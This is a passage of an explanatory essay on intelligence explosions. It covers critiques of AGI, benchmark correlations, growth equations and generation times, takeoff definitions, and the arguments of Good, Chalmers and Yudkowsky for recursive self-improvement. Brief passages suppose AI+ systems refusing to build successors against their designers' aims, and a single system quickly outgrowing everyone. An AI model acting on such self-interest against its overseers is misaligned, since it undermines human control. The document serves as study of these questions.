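The objection that nobody can rank minds from less to more intelligent is harder to answer. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept that some systems are more general than others, but reject what they call the linear model, in which AI moves up a single scale from narrow systems to human level and then to superintelligence. They think of intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are enormously many goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, so any single score will be partly arbitrary.

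Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in memory, while another scores 60 in both. If the two abilities count equally, the second system has the higher average, 60 to 55. If mathematics counts three times as much as memory, the first leads 72.5 to 60. Both weightings are reasonable, and nothing about the systems shows which to use.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to remain "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence can be far better than any human at one task and worse than most humans at another, sometimes within the same subject. An image classifier may recognise objects very reliably and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions, yet critics often take errors like the classifier's as proof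 that a system understands nothing. Success can also mislead, because a high score on an IQ test may indicate wider abilities in a person but doesn't necessarily do so in a machine.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is weaker where it concerns humans. They draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who believed that people have several distinct intelligences, and they describe the correlations between different intellectual skills as poor. Yet since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have repeatedly found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a weighted combination of the test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. If five tests all had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, this factor would account for 60 per cent of the variation. In human studies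 it usually accounts for roughly half, so a single number captures much of the difference between people on such tests but leaves out about as much.

Language models show an even stronger pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found 65.6 per cent. Epoch AI compared the rankings produced by 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 even for benchmarks in different categories. This agreement is why Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

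These figures do not show that each model has a single underlying ability. Newer models are usually trained with more compute and better methods, which raise almost all scores together. Epoch AI cautions that including models released years apart strengthens the correlations, because such models differ on nearly any task. Many benchmarks also test much the same thing, as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* points out. There are also exceptions to the correlations. In the study of 19 models, coding scores were almost uncorrelated with scores on a test of difficult general knowledge, though few models had taken both tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also describes a smaller second dimension in the scores, which it names after Anthropic's Claude models.

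More importantly, the correlations come from comparing models with each other, not with people. Models could rank in the same order on every test even if all of them were superhuman at mathematics and very bad at retaining new memories. A single scale is therefore a reasonable way to rank similar language models, but a much weaker guide to which human jobs a model could do.

Even if everyone agreed on the ranking, they would still need to decide how far apart the systems were. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses chess ratings to explain why this matters for claims about explosive growth. A player's Elo rating is based on the logarithm of the odds of winning, so equal steps in rating multiply the odds by the same factor.

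| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 |

Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, so people often describe their progress as linear. The same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither description is wrong, and the game results give no reason to prefer one over the other.

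Some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers often measure the mean time between failures. A system that succeeds at 90 per cent of its tasks fails once in ten on average, at 99 per cent once in a hundred, and at 99.9 per cent once in a thousand. At 100 per cent, the average gap between failures would be infinite, but the system would only have become perfect at that kind of task. Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that comes from the choice of measurement. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact.

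He applies the point to time horizons, a popular measure of AI progress based on how long skilled humans take to do the tasks an AI system can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be completely reliable at tasks like those in the test, but it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity. So a curve that rises sharply is evidence of an explosion in whatever it measures, which may be much narrower than intelligence.

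If a quantity reaches infinity at some date, its logarithm does so at the same date, so switching between the two scales cannot create or remove that kind of explosion. But it can change whether growth looks faster or slower than exponential, and people usually have only that shorter-term pattern to go on.

### AGI as a research goal

Other critics care less about whether general intelligence exists than about what happens when a whole field tries to build it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways talk of AGI leads researchers to choose goals badly.

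- People use the same word for different aims and wrongly assume that they agree.
- Vague claims about intelligence are hard to test, which makes existing problems with weak experiments worse.
- Researchers present the choice of which abilities count as purely technical, although it depends on what people value.
- Money, fashion and luck can decide which goals the field adopts.
- Developers rely on a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it.
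- The people AI affects, and experts in other disciplines, have little say.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the ability to do valuable work, but press reports in December 2024 suggested that the company's agreement with Microsoft used a different test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific and more varied goals, chosen by a wider group of people. If the field must have one overall goal, they would choose supporting and benefiting human beings. That is surely a better aim than AGI, but it is no more precise, and people would disagree about it at least as much.

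In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. A nuclear explosion was unmistakable and changed the world at once. They expect AGI to be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects, because no particular level of ability has special significance and businesses take a long time to adopt new technology. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give governments and other companies no reason to act differently.

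They think every kind of definition of AGI has a problem. If AGI means outperforming people at most jobs, it depends partly on laws and institutions, and no laboratory test can detect it. If it means thinking as humans do, researchers have no good way to look inside a system and check. If it means high benchmark scores, developers can meet the standard without making anything very useful. They also distinguish capability, which belongs to a system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do, so in their view even a very capable system need not be powerful.

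The disagreement between OpenAI and ARC Prize over GPT-6 Astra supports the prediction that people would not recognise AGI when they saw it. But the claim that an AGI threshold has no practical importance is less clearly right, because companies write such thresholds into their contracts.

The best defence of the term is that it works as a rough label. "General" can usefully compare systems even if there is no exact point at which a system becomes general, as Yudkowsky's ordering of ways to predict coin tosses illustrates. Chess computers, chatbots and agents that can do office work clearly differ in breadth, and people need a way to describe the difference. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves note that people disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, and that this disagreement can be healthy. They also concede that better accounts of AGI might avoid the traps they describe, and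 credit Morris and colleagues with some progress on this.

On balance, "AGI" is still a reasonable term for the broad direction in which AI is developing, but it is a poor basis for a contract, a law or a safety plan, because these need a threshold that people on different sides can check.

### What an intelligence explosion requires

The idea of an intelligence explosion depends little on the concept of AGI. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but his argument relies on just one of them, the design of better machines. A system could start the process by being very good at AI research, whatever its other abilities. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that progress would accelerate without limit, but they write that there could be AGI without anything close to recursive self-improvement, "or vice versa", and they call for early warning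 systems for recursive self-improvement.

However, a specialist in AI research would need fairly broad abilities. Besides writing code, researchers have to choose which experiments deserve scarce chips, interpret unclear results and decide what a better model should be able to do. To improve a model's medical advice, they need to be able to recognise good medical advice. The strong correlations between benchmarks make it more plausible, though not certain, that these research skills depend on the same general abilities as other intellectual work. If they do, AGI and automated AI research may arrive at about the same time.

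Ord points out that recent mathematical models of an intelligence explosion often describe growth in efficiency, which lets the same chips do more AI work, rather than growth in intelligence itself. Such a process could advance quickly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, but stall in subjects where no one can reliably grade them. It would lead to superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, only if it produced gains in almost every domain.

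Without the word "AGI", people can still ask how much AI research the systems do without human help, how quickly algorithmic efficiency rises as a result, and which other abilities improve along with it. These questions are easier to investigate than whether a system is generally intelligent. They also still apply if AI systems never go through a stage at which their abilities resemble a human's, which may be the case if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about strange intelligence. The usual sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence tends to hide this possibility, and anyone who waits for that stage before preparing for an intelligence explosion could be too late.

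## What would count as an intelligence explosion

Even researchers who expect AI to take over much of its own development define "intelligence explosion" differently. Some mean a period of extremely fast progress, while others mean growth along a mathematical curve on which ability becomes infinite at a definite date. The same events could count as an explosion under one definition but not the other.

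### Definitions in use

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their definition compares the speed of progress with what it would otherwise have been, but it doesn't specify how many years or how to measure an advance. Chan and colleagues leave a more precise test to future work.

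*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion much more strictly, as AI capabilities going to infinity in a finite time. It uses a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing hardware or other outside inputs.

A third definition comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, and described an explosion to them as AI developing better AI, "faster and better than the last time", so that abilities grow exponentially and the process eventually needs no human help. Taken literally, this is slightly inconsistent. In exponential growth every doubling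 takes the same time, but if each generation of AI arrives sooner and brings a larger proportional gain, doublings take less and less time, so growth is faster than exponential. Few interviewees worried about such distinctions, and they used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way. Only two disliked the term "intelligence explosion".

If AI progress sped up until a year's worth took five weeks, continued at that pace for six months and then stalled, there would be about five years of advances in half a year. This would fit Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, but not Cunningham and colleagues', which requires something to become infinite. The stricter definition is useful for sorting equations, but it would exclude almost anything that could physically happen, including events that governments would urgently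 need to prepare for. The looser definition is better for most purposes, even though people could disagree about borderline cases.

### Automation, self-improvement and the singularity

Full automation of AI research would not guarantee an explosion. Suppose AI systems have replaced every researcher at a company and then double algorithmic efficiency. The company can now run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. If efficiency then rises 1.74 times as fast as before in absolute terms, its percentage growth rate falls by 13 per cent, because efficiency itself has doubled. If it rises 2.3 times as fast, its percentage growth rate increases by 15 per cent.

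Cunningham and colleagues express this as an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when A rises by 1 per cent. The two cases have elasticities of 0.8 and 1.2. Progress accelerates by itself only when the elasticity, added up over every route by which A affects its own growth, is above 1. The elasticity can change, so an acceleration may be temporary.

They also distinguish being able to automate research from actually automating it. AI might match human researchers at the same cost while companies kept employing people, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly.

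Recursive self-improvement is a weaker condition still, because the feedback can be real but too small to notice. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster. If its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast.

A speed-up can also happen only once. A coding tool that doubles researchers' output makes progress twice as fast, but progress then stays at that speed unless something else improves. A big enough jump could still compress years of progress into months. However, Chan and colleagues write that a software-driven explosion in their sense also requires self-sustaining acceleration. A tenfold jump followed by steady progress would fit their main definition but not this condition.

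Vinge used "singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite, and Ord uses "singular growth" for any curve that would reach infinity at a finite date. Greater-than-human intelligence could arrive without growth of this kind.

### Loops through software and chips

AI can improve AI in several ways, some much faster than others. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, training data or ways of running experiments. Developers can start using an improved system almost immediately on the chips they already have. Chan and colleagues focus on this loop because of that speed and because AI is already improving quickly at the work involved.

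In the chip-design loop, AI designs chips that do more computation for the same money or electricity. AI already helps with some of this work, but a new design is of no use until the chips are made and installed. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots help build and run factories to make more chips. Both hardware loops normally depend on manufacturing and construction that take years.

Even within one of these loops, some steps can take much longer than others. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, while developing a better pretraining method could take months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. The quickest loops are not necessarily the most powerful, since an agent that repeatedly rewrites its own instructions will probably soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same.

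The loops can also reinforce each other. Better software makes AI more useful for designing chips, and better chips allow more software experiments. A software intelligence explosion is therefore only one possible kind, though it could begin soonest.

### Fast and slow takeoff

"Takeoff" usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. An intelligence explosion that reached superintelligence in eight months would count as a moderate takeoff.

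In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require growth of 19 per cent a year over those four years, whereas the world economy now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year and takes about 23 years to double.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looks for past periods in which the economy doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled in four times as many. World output apparently doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. Another case probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. Estimates for such early periods are very uncertain, but they suggest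 that growth can speed up abruptly.

The result of Christiano's test depends on how AI affects the economy as well as how fast the technology improves. An example in the discussion of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as humans to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, world output would have grown by 98 per cent, just short of the doubling needed for a slow takeoff. If AI's output grew tenfold each year, world output would have risen by only about an eighth before its first one-year doubling.

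A company might also do years' worth of AI research in months while most other businesses carried on as before. An explosion in AI abilities could then be well under way before it showed up in economic statistics.

### Growth curves

The simplest equation for AI improving AI is

dA/dt = kA^p

- A is algorithmic efficiency, or some other measure of how good the AI systems are.
- dA/dt is how fast A is rising at a given moment.
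- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- p is the growth exponent. When A doubles, the speed at which it rises is multiplied by 2^p.

The growth exponent, p, is the elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues use, in the special case where that elasticity is constant. It differs from the returns to research effort, r, but in the usual model of fully automated research with a fixed stock of chips, p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

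To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^p and integrate. If A starts at A₀, then for any p other than 1,

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

If p is below 1, A keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With p = 0.5, for example, A eventually rises in proportion to the square of time. If p is 1, A grows exponentially, following A(t) = A₀e^(kt), and every doubling takes the same time.

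If p is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last. The expression in the square brackets falls to zero at

t* = 1 ÷ [(p−1) × k × A₀^(p−1)]

and A goes to infinity as it does so. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line at t* but never crosses it. Mathematicians call this line a vertical asymptote. The table shows the three kinds of growth when A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
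|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 years | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 years | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 years | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |
| 10 years | 36 | 22,026 | No value |

With p = 2, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first year.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Chan and colleagues note that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that chips can run only so fast, so the equation must fail before t*. Until it fails, it could still describe a large rise in ability quite accurately. Similarly, exponential growth describes bacteria multiplying in a dish well, even though the dish eventually fills up.

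### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation with A^p, any growth faster than exponential leads to infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a result of choosing a power of A, and that other equations behave differently. His main example is

dA/dt = kA log A

where log is the natural logarithm and A starts above 1. The percentage growth rate is k log A, which rises without limit as A rises. A therefore eventually overtakes every exponential, since an exponential has a fixed growth rate.

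To see why A never becomes infinite, consider its logarithm, L. The speed at which L rises equals the percentage growth rate of A, so dL/dt = kL. This means that L grows exponentially, and an exponential is finite at every date. A itself is e raised to the power L, so it is finite too. Its growth is doubly exponential:

A(t) = A₀^(e^(kt))

If L doubles every year, A is squared every year. Starting from 10, A goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. After ten years it has 1,025 digits, but it still never becomes infinite.

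For any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) stays positive, each small gain dA takes a time of dA ÷ f(A). The time A needs to reach infinity is therefore the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ upwards, and A reaches infinity in a finite time only if this integral is finite. For f(A) = A², the integral is 1/A₀, which is finite. For f(A) = A log A, the integral grows as log(log A), which increases extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so A never reaches infinity in a finite time.

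Growth like this could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of A. Ord found that Kurzweil had proposed the same equation in 2003. Although Kurzweil is associated with the singularity, he thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. However, only a narrow range of equations produces this kind of growth. Replacing log A with (log A)^1.01 is enough to bring back the vertical asymptote.

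### Generation time

The equations so far assume that every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, a better system has to be finished before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time".

He compares it to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The sound gets louder in steps, because it has to travel back to the microphone before the equipment can amplify it again. If the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, so treating the growth as continuous introduces little error. The approximation is less accurate when each loop takes months.

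Suppose A rises in steps, with each new value equal to the old value plus its square. This is the step-by-step version of p = 2. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A is still finite after any finite number of steps. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date, so A cannot reach infinity by then.

Singular growth therefore requires loops that keep getting shorter. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the lengths of successive loops, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂ and so on are the gains from them, Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

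- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

The proof has three cases. If the loop times have a finite sum, infinitely many loops finish by a definite date, and if the total gain grows without limit, A passes every level before that date. If the loop times have no finite sum, only finitely many loops finish by any given date. If the gains have a finite sum, A can never rise by more than that sum.

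A singularity requires the total length of all the loops to be finite, and this can fail even if the loops shrink towards zero. If they take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their total length grows without limit, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, the next four terms also add up to more than 1/2, and so on. There is then no singularity, however much A gains in each loop. But if the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 101 years, and growth would be singular even if the nth loop added only 1/n to A.

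Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose each loop takes three months, but A doubles in the first loop, quadruples in the second and rises eightfold in the third. The doubling time falls from three months to six weeks to one month, and approaches zero if the pattern continues. But the generation time stays at three months, so growth is not singular.

### Solomonoff's four years

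In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of shrinking generation times. Computing speeds had been doubling about every two years, a form of Moore's law. If AI systems took over the research behind this trend, the first doubling would still take two years. With chips twice as fast, they would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point computing speed would be infinite.

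The table compares this with a loop that speeds up in the same way but can never take less than three months, about as long as some of the largest training runs.

| Doublings completed | Speed | Date with no minimum | Date with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
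| 5 | 32 | 3.875 years | 4 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.4 days before year 4 | 5.25 years |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 minutes before year 4 | 7.75 years |

The two processes are identical for nearly four years. After that, the one with a minimum grows exponentially, doubling four times a year. The minimum prevents the singularity, but speed still increases sixteenfold every year and passes a million times its starting level before the end of the eighth year.

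The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the total time can be finite even if the chips improve more slowly than exponentially. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first and the first loop takes two years, all the loops together take 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

Neither model is realistic, because Moore's law has needed more and more researchers and money, and factories take time to produce a new generation of chips. The models still show that singular growth depends on repeatedly shortening the generation time. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring that time arbitrarily close to zero. If he is right, an explosion is more likely to involve growth that is faster than exponential but never singular.

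### From human speed to machine speed

Ord describes how such an explosion might develop if each loop improved A by a fixed percentage. At first humans do all the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the loop, so the growth rate rises and progress is faster than exponential. Eventually the loop gets about as short as it can, and growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster machine pace. Finally A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

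Suppose each loop improves A by 20 per cent. If a loop takes a year, A grows by 20 per cent a year. If AI systems cut the loop to a month, A grows about ninefold a year. The growth rate rises only while the loop is getting shorter, but it stays high afterwards. If each loop added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, A would rise in a straight line once the loop stopped shrinking.

The ceiling could have many causes. Even the best possible neural network might use its chips much less efficiently than some other kind of system. AI might also lack the data to learn certain skills, especially those that people find hard to put into words. An explosion could therefore end far below the limits of intelligence, and explosions that began with different systems might end at different levels.

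### Danger without a singularity

AI progress could become dangerously fast without following any of the more exotic curves. Ord considers a case where AI moves progress along the same path that human researchers would have taken, A(t), but ten times as fast, giving A(10t). If the original growth was exponential, the new growth is exponential too, but each year brings a decade's worth of progress at the old pace.

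If AI progress became ten times faster, a government that took a year to pass a law would end up regulating systems that would have taken ten years to develop at the old pace. A company three months ahead of a rival would have a lead equal to 30 months at the old pace, which might give it a decisive advantage. AI could speed up safety research too, but public debate, legislation and some kinds of testing probably could not speed up as much. These problems would be much the same whether or not progress could eventually become infinite.

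### What short-term measurements can show

Accelerating progress is not enough to show that a singularity is coming. Suppose an important measure of AI, A, grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Under the equation with A^p, these figures would imply that p was above 1 and that a singularity was coming. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date.

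Even if the equation with A^p is correct, a small error in p can change the forecast completely. If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, then after one year A is 2.70 when p is 0.99, 2.72 when p is 1, and 2.73 when p is 1.01. No existing measure of AI could reliably distinguish these values. But the percentage growth rate keeps falling if p is 0.99, while A reaches infinity after 100 years if p is 1.01.

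Whether growth is singular depends on the whole curve, so measuring one stretch of it cannot settle the question. Slow growth might speed up later, and a period of acceleration does not guarantee singular growth. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and at how far and how fast developers can shorten the loop. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

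## The argument that smarter machines would build still smarter ones

The growth equations show what happens if each generation of AI improves the next by a given amount, but not why we should expect that improvement. I. J. Good gave a reason in three sentences in 1965, and most later arguments for an intelligence explosion are repaired or extended versions of his.

### Good's argument in numbered steps

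1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
4. A better designer can always design a machine that is better still at designing, and better by enough to keep the process going.
5. So once one ultraintelligent machine exists, a series of better and better machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

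Good stated every step except step 4, which his argument assumes. Without it, the argument supports only one round of improvement. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine would be a better designer than any person, so it should be able to design a better machine. But the second machine might be only slightly better than the first, and the third might improve on the second by even less, so that no later machine was ever much better than the first.

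Good also inferred what would happen from what an ultraintelligent machine could do. He expected such machines to design all later machines, and declined to guess what principles they would use. He did not consider that they, or their owners, might prefer to stop designing new ones.

### From human level to superintelligence

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reworked the argument so that critics could see exactly what they had to deny. He labelled three levels of intelligence, which he judged purely by behaviour.

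| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI | At least as intelligent as an average human |
| AI+ | More intelligent than the most intelligent human |
| AI++ | At least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse |

His argument has three premises, each with the qualification "absent defeaters", which covers disasters and decisions to stop:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
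3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concluded that there would be AI++, or superintelligence, before too long. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought years was also a reasonable guess for the later steps, but his conclusion would be true even if superintelligence came several decades after human-level AI. Someone could therefore accept his argument and still doubt that years of progress will ever happen in months.

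Chalmers gave two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. However, he would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, and he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

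The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent. Copying a brain is not obviously extendible either, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning does seem extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. The premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010, because developers have repeatedly extended the same basic method with more compute, more data and better training, and their models have become much more capable.

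For the third premise, Chalmers imagined a series of systems in which each creates the next. His argument depends on what he called the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good had assumed this without stating it. If a system 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator can always build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence keeps rising along the series.

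Chalmers saw that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, gains of 10 per cent per generation would reach it in 49 generations, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

He also showed that the argument does not need to treat intelligence as a single quantity, which matters if abilities do not fit on one scale. Suppose that programming skill is self-amplifying, meaning that better programmers can create systems that program better still, by at least the same proportion. Programming skill would then explode. Scientific ability would explode with it only if a large enough rise in programming skill always brought some rise in scientific ability. Chalmers thought programming skill more plausibly linked to scientific ability than to happiness, though a brilliant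 designer might still build happy systems without being happy itself.

### What could stop a capable machine

Chalmers defined a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He did not include everything that could prevent an explosion, because including everything would make the argument true by definition. If machines could not design much better successors, for example, that would refute the proportionality thesis but not count as a defeater.

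Some defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others concern motives. People might choose not to build AI+, or governments might prevent it by law or by force. AI+ systems might also refuse to create successors, because people designed them to refuse or because they realised successors would not be in their interests.

Chalmers thought that motives were the most likely reason an explosion would not happen, but he doubted that prevention could last. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not try to block AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. A single AI+ that valued making successors might be enough to restart the process, unless similarly capable systems kept it in check.

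### Why the size of each gain matters

Chalmers gives an example of how the proportionality thesis could fail, in which a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares this series with a constant gain of 10 per cent and with a case in between, where the first gain is 10 per cent and later gains are a half, a third, a quarter and so on of that first gain. Each series starts from an intelligence of 100.

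| Generations | Constant 10% | Gain shrinks as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … | Gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 124.8 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 133.0 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 155.6 | 121.4 |
| 100 | 1,378,061 | 166.7 | 121.4 |

All three series start with the same improvement, and every machine in them is better than its designer. But the series with halving gains never gets past 121.4, because the gains add up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 percentage points and compounding adds only a little more. In general, if every gain is positive, intelligence rises without limit only when the gains have an infinite sum.

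The middle column meets that condition, but intelligence there takes about 620 generations to double and about six billion to increase tenfold, which is nothing like an explosion. So Good's hidden premise must rule out a ceiling and also require the gains to stay large for long enough to matter.

Even if each generation improves on the last by the same percentage, progress can still be slow. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, points out on its blog that savings at 1 per cent interest grow exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich. The 49 generations needed to reach a hundred times human intelligence would take about four years if each lasted a month, but 98 years if each lasted two years.

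In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his article and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have both tried to say more about when the thesis would hold.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the argument's hidden premise as a question about investment. An AI can use its mental work to get more computing power or better algorithms, which let it do more mental work. He called the gains from this process the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

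He introduced the idea with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The important number is k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes, or 14 doublings, when the level had grown about 16,000 times.

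The growth was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, when fission products broke down. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the return and the delay. Yudkowsky used k as a label for three views about AI, though he did not claim that minds behave like uranium.

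| Return | Yudkowsky's name | Reason to expect it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing | Millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one, and life goes on much as before |
| k slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades | AI gradually speeds up growth across the whole economy |
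| k far above 1, with little delay | Intelligence explosion | An AI can improve its own hardware and basic algorithms, which people have never been able to do with their brains | One system quickly outgrows everyone else |

The fizzle can happen even if an AI reinvests everything. Suppose work w improves performance by log(w). With w = 1,000, the first gain is 6.908. If the AI adds that gain to its work and tries again, it gets log(1,006.908), or 6.915. The next attempt also gives 6.915.

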